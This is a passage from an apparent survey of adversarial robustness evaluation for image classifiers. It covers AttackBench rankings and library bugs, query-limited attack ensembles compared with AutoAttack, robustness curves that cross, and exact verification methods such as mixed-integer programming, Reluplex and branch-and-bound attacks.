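Nearly all the leading attacks make the length of each step independent of the gradient's length, and all the top-ranked attacks reduce the step size during the run. Adam and momentum are less common among them. These correlations come from comparing whole attacks, so they do not show how much each feature contributes to an attack's strength.

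AttackBench shares authors with both sigma-zero and DDN, its leading attacks under l0 and l2. The common rules and published code limit the room for bias, but the rankings still depend on which attacks are included. Under l0, sigma-zero was compared with only five other implementations, all of which use gradients. In the later tests with a fixed limit on changed pixels, the random search GRS beat it easily on CIFAR-10.

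### One attack, several results

Different versions of the same attack sometimes scored very differently. The version of APGD in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored 26% under l1 on CIFAR-10, while the original code scored 90.9%. ART starts each attack from five points by default, and the original starts from one. The extra restarts used up the queries before the search reached the smaller budgets. Without a query limit, the same default could have helped.

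Some code for FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack also wastes queries by computing the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough.

On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2% under l2 and 39.1% under l-infinity. The version in AdvLib, a library by two of the benchmark's authors, scored 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the DLR loss. This difference alone can hardly explain gaps of almost 60 points, because the two versions got similar results on CIFAR-10.

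Besides the crashes in Foolbox and Torchattacks mentioned earlier, they found that the original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless every starting image is already misclassified. They count five programming errors but describe only these three.

Their detailed results seem to show another fault. Torchattacks' version of APGD stopped after one forward pass when it attacked images in batches under l2. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, it was counted as successful on 5.2% of images, probably those the network already got wrong. In an l-infinity test with one image at a time, the same library's APGD scored 98.5%, level with the original code.

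The failed run has a published score of 66.2%, although an attack that succeeds on no images should score 0. The scores of attacks that fail on many images are therefore doubtful. The highest-scoring attacks succeed on nearly every image, so this problem should hardly affect them.

### Ensembles with a query limit

AttackBench gives every attack the same number of queries and scores each one separately. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the same score to build ensembles of attacks, aiming to get as close as possible to the attack frontier with a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

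The pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including APGD_min. Each can also target the nine most likely wrong classes, and most can restart from five random points. A single run may use up to 1,000 queries. The distance is recorded at regular points during each run, which shows what a shorter run would have found without running the attack again.

They build the ensemble one step at a time:

1. Start with no queries assigned to any attack.
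2. For each possible increase in an attack's queries, compute the gain in the average optimality score.
3. Divide the gain by the number of extra queries, and make the increase with the highest ratio.
4. Repeat until the queries run out or no increase helps.

If 400 more queries for one attack would add 0.4 points and 1,000 more for another would add 0.7, the method chooses the 400 because they add 0.1 points per hundred queries, compared with 0.07 for the other attack. It never removes queries, so the 8,000-query ensemble extends the 4,000-query one, and an evaluator can resume a test instead of starting again.

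The best single attacks do not always make the best ensemble. DDN led AttackBench under l2 but is in none of the three l2 ensembles. ALMA, which was outside the top five, is in all three, with 1,000 queries for its basic run. In AttackBench's tests, ALMA was close to the frontier on some networks and far from it on others. An attack like this can be useful in an ensemble if other attacks succeed where it fails.

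Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model. The table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The last two columns show the number of models on which the 12,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Norm | AutoAttack, mean score | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries | At least as strong by score | At least as strong at the usual budget |
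|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 97.83% | 97.83% | 98.61% | 98.94% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| l2 | 97.14% | 98.83% | 99.36% | 99.56% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| l-infinity | 99.23% | 99.29% | 99.47% | 99.57% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensembles have the clearest advantage under l2. At the usual budget, the largest one lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, on average. Under l1, the average advantage was 0.6 points.

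Under l-infinity, the most commonly tested norm, which attack does better depends on the measure. The ensemble scores better on ten models, always by less than one point. At the usual budget, AutoAttack is ahead on eight models and by 0.2 points on average.

The l-infinity scores are also uncertain because AutoAttack does not produce a curve. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve flattens as ε grows, a straight line lies above it, which enlarges the area and lowers AutoAttack's score. This error could be as large as some of the differences under l-infinity. It cannot explain the l2 result, because the ensemble is also ahead at the usual budget, where AutoAttack's value comes directly from a run.

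AutoAttack needs fewer queries to test a single perturbation budget. At the usual l-infinity budget, it averaged about 5,100 queries per image, less than half as many as the largest ensemble. But the ensemble's queries produce the whole curve, while AutoAttack has to be run again for each additional budget.

The pool has no gradient-free attacks, so its frontier may be far too high for a model that masks its gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles do not evaluate such defences faithfully.

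### When robustness curves cross

A whole curve also helps compare models, because which one is more robust can depend on ε. Suppose the smallest adversarial perturbation is 0.6 for every image on one model, while on another it is 0.3 for half the images and 1.2 for the other half. At a budget of 0.5, robust accuracy is 100% for the first model and 50% for the second. At 0.8, it is 0% for the first and still 50% for the second.

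Scionis and colleagues found pairs of models whose robustness ranking reverses as the budget grows. At the usual l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a model by Wang and colleagues, trained for l-infinity, has a robust accuracy of 70.3%, while a model by Maini and colleagues, trained for three norms at once, has 58.9%. At larger budgets, the Maini model has the higher robust accuracy. Under l-infinity, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair, on ImageNet, whose ranking reversed beyond the usual budget.

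They also ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under l2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under l-infinity. These counts probably overstate how often the choice of budget matters in practice, because the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images at very small budgets, and can depend on the few images still classified correctly at very large ones.

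Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank models without choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model achieves against the ensemble, and these distances give a defence frontier. A model's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under that frontier.

The index removes the need to choose ε, but it gives every budget equal weight and can hide the fact that two models' curves cross. Under l2, the Maini model scores 60.4% and the Wang model 59.5%, so they look almost equal even though they are more than 11 points apart at the usual budget. Someone who knows which perturbation sizes matter for an application would learn more from the curves.

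Nested ensembles can also save work when a new model is clearly worse than an established one. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established model's curve after 12,000, testing can stop, because more queries can only lower the new model's curve. The established model's curve is still only an upper bound.

### Predicting the result of a longer attack

The ranking of models by robustness can also change with the length of the attack, even at the same ε. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, 2026) studied 42 pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn images into feature vectors. They added a linear classifier to each encoder and attacked the combined model using PGD with an l2 limit of 0.25. "Budget" in the title means the computation spent on the attack, not ε.

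Of the images that the ViT-B/16 encoder classified correctly before the attack, 60.1% were still classified correctly after 10 PGD steps, but only 8.4% after 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, the same increase in steps lowered this share by only 2.0 points. Both tests used five restarts for each of two step sizes. Running the short test on all the encoders took about 2 hours of GPU time, and the long one took 41. Huang and colleagues therefore asked whether they could tell from the short test which encoders needed the long one.

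They record four numbers for each image:

- M, the true class's lead over its nearest rival in logits;
- L, the largest fall in that lead that the gradient at the original image predicts within the limit;
- D₁, the actual fall after one full-length step along the gradient;
- D_k, the largest fall found by either that step or PGD with k steps.

Dividing by L gives three coordinates:

slack λ = M / L

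shortfall κ = (L − D₁) / L

drift ρ = (D_k − D₁) / L

Slack measures how large the original lead is compared with the predicted fall. Shortfall measures how far the single step falls short of the prediction, and drift measures how much PGD adds to the single step. Since the remaining lead is M − D_k, dividing it by L gives:

m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ

The image survives if m is positive.

Two images with M = 1.2 and L = 1 can both have m = 0.2 for different reasons. On the first, the single step lowers the lead by 1.0 and ten PGD steps add nothing. Its slack is 1.2, and its shortfall and drift are 0. On the second, the single step lowers the lead by only 0.7, but PGD lowers it by 1.0, so its shortfall and drift are both 0.3. PGD was still finding better directions on the second image, and if a longer run lowered the lead by another 0.3, the image would be misclassified.

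In one encoder, Huang and colleagues compared images with similar slack and a similar difference between drift and shortfall. When drift and shortfall were both low, 91.7% of the images survived 200 steps, compared with 33.3% when both were high and cancelled out.

The same pattern appeared across encoders. The rank correlation between an encoder's median drift after 10 steps and its later loss was 0.811, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The survival rate after 10 steps had almost no correlation with later loss (−0.006). Without dividing by L, the extra fall from PGD gave a correlation of 0.580, so the scaling matters. The correlation for drift was also high on 11 held-out encoders (0.882), under an l-infinity limit (0.819) and with cross-entropy APGD in place of PGD (0.833). Many of the 42 encoders belong to the same families, and allowing for this widens the 95% interval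 for the main result to 0.423–0.945.

Seventeen encoders lost at least 20 points between the short and long tests. If an evaluator could run the long test on only 11 encoders, the 11 with the highest drift would all be among those 17. The 11 with the highest survival rate would include five of them, about as many as a random choice would.

Drift shows which models to test further, but it does not replace the longer attack or predict results at a larger ε. Most of the encoders had no adversarial training. The four robust encoders that Huang and colleagues examined separately lost nothing between 10 and 200 steps, mainly because their slack was much larger at such a small ε. The method therefore still needs testing on robust models at the ε values that leaderboards use.

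## Comparing attacks with the true worst case

The attack frontier records the smallest perturbations anyone has found, but a smaller one may exist for any image. On a small network, a solver can either find the smallest adversarial perturbation or prove that none exists within the budget. Researchers have used such solvers to measure how far attacks fall short of the true worst case.

### Turning a network into inequalities

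Exact methods depend on the structure of ReLU networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear and finding the best attack is easy, but a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, represent each unit's state by a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input v lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, its output h must satisfy:

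h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ v − l(1 − a)

When a is 0, the first and third conditions force h to be 0. When a is 1, the second and fourth force h to equal v. The four conditions and an l-infinity budget are all linear, so a mixed-integer programming solver can handle the whole problem.

Such a solver uses branch and bound to avoid trying every pattern. It first lets each variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound on the margin. If the bound is negative, the region contains no adversarial example. Otherwise the solver picks a unit, splits the problem into a case where the unit is on and a case where it is off, and bounds each separately.

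*Reluplex*, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, is a satisfiability solver, meaning it checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the algorithm lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, fixes the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

### An example with two hidden units

This made-up classifier depends on a single pixel value, which the attacker can change by δ. It has two hidden units and a margin M, which is positive when the classifier is wrong:

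h₁ = ReLU(δ + 0.1)

h₂ = ReLU(δ − 0.1)

M = −0.3 − h₁ + 4h₂

Suppose the budget is 0.3. At the original image, the margin M is −0.4 and only h₁ is on, so the gradient is −1 and gradient ascent lowers the pixel value. At δ = −0.1, h₁ switches off. M is now −0.3 and stays there if the pixel value falls further. The gradient there is zero, so the attack stops while the classifier is still correct.

An exact search goes through the patterns instead:

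| h₁ | h₂ | Range of δ | Margin | Highest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.3 to −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| on | off | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.4 − δ | −0.3 |
| on | on | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3δ − 0.8 | 0.1 |
| off | on | impossible | | |

Raising the value by 0.3 fools the classifier, and the smallest change that reaches the boundary is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. Gradient ascent would also have reached the answer from a random start above 0.1. Such starts make up a third of the allowed range here, but with thousands of pixel values the share can be tiny.

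With a budget of 0.2, no adversarial example exists, and branch and bound can prove it. A crude bound treats the units separately. It allows h₁ to be as low as 0 and h₂ as high as 0.1, so the margin is at most 0.1. This bound is inconclusive because it combines two values that cannot occur together. Splitting on whether h₂ is off or on resolves this. If h₂ is off, the margin is at most −0.3. If h₂ is on, δ is at least 0.1, so h₁ is at least 0.2 and the margin is at most −0.1.

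### Why exact search is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, extended the proof to the special case of finding an adversarial example within a budget. Anyone can check a proposed example quickly, so the problem is in NP. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, they built a ReLU network that computes a logical formula, so that an adversarial example exists only if some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula. An efficient attack that always found an adversarial example when one existed would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

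The proof concerns the worst case and uses networks built for the purpose. In trained networks, many units cannot switch state within the budget, so the solver can leave them out. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 units at an l-infinity budget of 0.1. In the adversarially trained network, an average of 546 units could switch, and solving took 136 seconds per image. In the other, trained to minimise a provable bound on the loss, only 121 could switch, and solving took 3.5 seconds.

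### How far attacks fall short

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units and about 20,000 weights. They attacked ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. Starting from each attack's result, they used Reluplex in a binary search to find the minimum distance to within 0.001.

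The attack's l-infinity distances were on average within 12% of the minimum, both on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one. In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found. When the attack did badly for one target class, it often did badly for others on the same image, because the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example.

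The averages cover only the cases that Reluplex finished, which were 38 of 90 on the ordinary network and 81 of 90 on the adversarially trained one. On the ordinary network, the finished cases had closer adversarial examples on average. The attack's mean distance was 0.042 for these cases and 0.063 for all 90, so the 12% figure may not hold for the unfinished cases.

The exact distances also show that adversarial training worked on this network. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both versions, adversarial training raised the mean minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the attack give a factor of 4.3, so the attack's errors hardly affected the comparison. On seven of the 35 cases, however, the adversarially trained network had the smaller minimum distance.

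Tjeng and colleagues measured robust accuracy on whole test sets, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The table converts their error rates. Its last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, counting only images the network classifies correctly before the attack. The fully connected network was trained adversarially, and the others were trained with a provable bound.

| Network | Units | Budget | PGD | Exact search | Missed by PGD |
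|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 400 | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 6,244 | 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% | 15–18% |
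| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 18–23% |

Some results are ranges because the solver ran out of time on some images. The four MNIST convolutional rows describe separate networks, each trained for its own budget.

PGD's misses were concentrated among images whose nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good starting points. A run succeeds only if the gradient leads from its starting point to an adversarial example, and few starting points qualify when the nearest adversarial example is almost out of range. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that most of its adversarial examples lie just inside the budget, which would make it look robust to PGD.

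That comparison used only PGD, and a pool of attacks should come closer to the true worst case. Marro and Lombardi ran seven simple attacks, including PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and Brendel–Bethge, and kept the smallest l-infinity distance that any of them found for each image. They then computed the exact minimum distances with the solver by Tjeng and colleagues. The study covered about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used about 45,000 processor-core hours. It tested nine small networks per dataset, each with between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters.

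The pool's mean distance was 4.1% above the exact value on MNIST and 2.2% above it on CIFAR-10. Much faster settings gave 4.7% and 2.0%. On these networks, an attack frontier was therefore a close estimate of the exact distance. Marro and Lombardi left out the images for which the solver could not prove an optimum, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks also classified only 32% to 56% of unaltered images correctly.

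A small error in distance can still matter for robust accuracy. If an attack overestimates every distance by 4%, it misses each image whose true minimum lies in roughly the top 4% of the budget. The error in robust accuracy depends on how many images fall in that range.

### Attacks that search through unit patterns

The same machinery can serve as an attack on networks too large for a complete proof. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, had already proposed optimising directly over a network's linear regions. BaB-Attack, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, adds bounds and starts from the near misses of ordinary attacks. Two searches run in parallel:

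- One works down from the top of the tree. It fixes the states of several units at once, computes a bound on the margin for each combination on a graphics processor, and discards the regions where the bound rules out an adversarial example. It then samples from the rest, favouring those with higher bounds.
- The other works up from images on which PGD nearly succeeded. It holds most units in the state they have for that image, frees the others, and gives the much smaller problem to a mixed-integer solver.

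An ordinary verifier usually splits the region with the worst bound first. This produces a wide, shallow search tree, which is useful for proving robustness but rarely leads to a concrete adversarial example. BaB-Attack instead moves quickly to deep parts of the tree, without guaranteeing that it will cover every region.

In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on images that no verifier could certify and no standard attack could break. The standard attacks were AutoAttack and PGD with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps. BaB-Attack broke some of these images, so AutoAttack and half a million PGD steps had missed adversarial examples that existed. BaB-Attack was about ten times as fast as a general mixed-integer solver, but still slower than gradient attacks.

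### Certificates and the bracket

A verifier can sometimes prove that no adversarial example exists even when it cannot find the exact worst case. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) replaces each ReLU with a looser linear condition. The resulting set contains every output the attacker can produce, along with some that are impossible. If no output in this set changes the prediction, the image is certified as robust. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound.

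The width of this bracket depends heavily on how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues narrowed it to 0.31 points at 8/255 on the residual CIFAR-10 network in the table, but that network classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly. On an MNIST network with just 500 units, trained using another kind of bound, their solver left a bracket from 69.19% to 85.64%. When they set most of the network's smallest weights to zero, its ordinary accuracy barely changed but the bracket shrank to between 81.74% and 84.97%, so most of the original width came from the difficulty of the proof.

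The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives an idea of what current tools can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 test cases. The winner was α,β-CROWN, the verifier that supplies the bounds for BaB-Attack.

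Some of the networks are now large, but the tasks remain limited. An ImageNet network with 138 million parameters appears in only 18 cases, and some of those involve changing only a single pixel. Two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 have about 70,000 parameters each, classify roughly 60% of unaltered images correctly, and are tested with a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one.

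The competition's results do not show how wide the bracket is on a full test set. For the two transformers, the benchmark's designers removed every image that PGD broke with 1,000 restarts and every image that a quick bound certified. They kept 100 of the remaining images for each network, so a tool's score measures how many of these undecided cases it can settle. Other tests are needed to measure the bracket for leading CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and ImageNet models at 4/255.

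Even a complete verifier is exact only up to rounding. Many verifiers model the network in real-number arithmetic, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, so an image very close to the decision boundary can fall on different sides in the two calculations. In 2026, the organisers began requiring every counterexample to stay exactly within the input limits. They accepted counterexamples whose output missed the required condition by up to 0.0001, but did not use these to overrule another tool's proof.

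### From small networks to large ones

Nobody can compute exact distances for the leading models, so the small gaps measured above are useful only if they also hold for those models. Carlini and colleagues take their results as support for the claim in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is representative of gradient attacks in general. The evidence in that paper was that PGD reached similar final losses from many random starts on its networks. If the local maxima are all about equally high, an attack that misses the highest one still reaches a loss close to it.

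Agreement between runs is weak evidence, though, because they can all reach the same wrong answer. When a network's logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, no run moves from its starting point, and every run on a correctly classified image ends with a loss of zero. On networks with imbalanced gradients, PGD kept missing adversarial examples even with 100 restarts. Carlini and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem on their own small network, where a small step towards the true minimum let gradient descent find it, but random steps did not help significantly. Disagreement between runs is more informative because it shows that at least some of them missed the worst case, as happened with logit pairing.

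The exact results do not show a steady trend with network size either. Tjeng and colleagues also tested a convolutional MNIST network with 48,064 units, ten times as many as the network in the table has. At a budget of 0.1, PGD missed about 7% of the larger network's vulnerable images, compared with 11% for the smaller network. At 0.3, it missed about 34%, compared with 21%.

Selection may also make the measured gaps between attacks and the true worst case smaller than those on top leaderboard models. Solvers finish most easily on networks in which few units can switch within the perturbation budget. These networks are close to linear within that budget, and gradient attacks work best on nearly linear functions.
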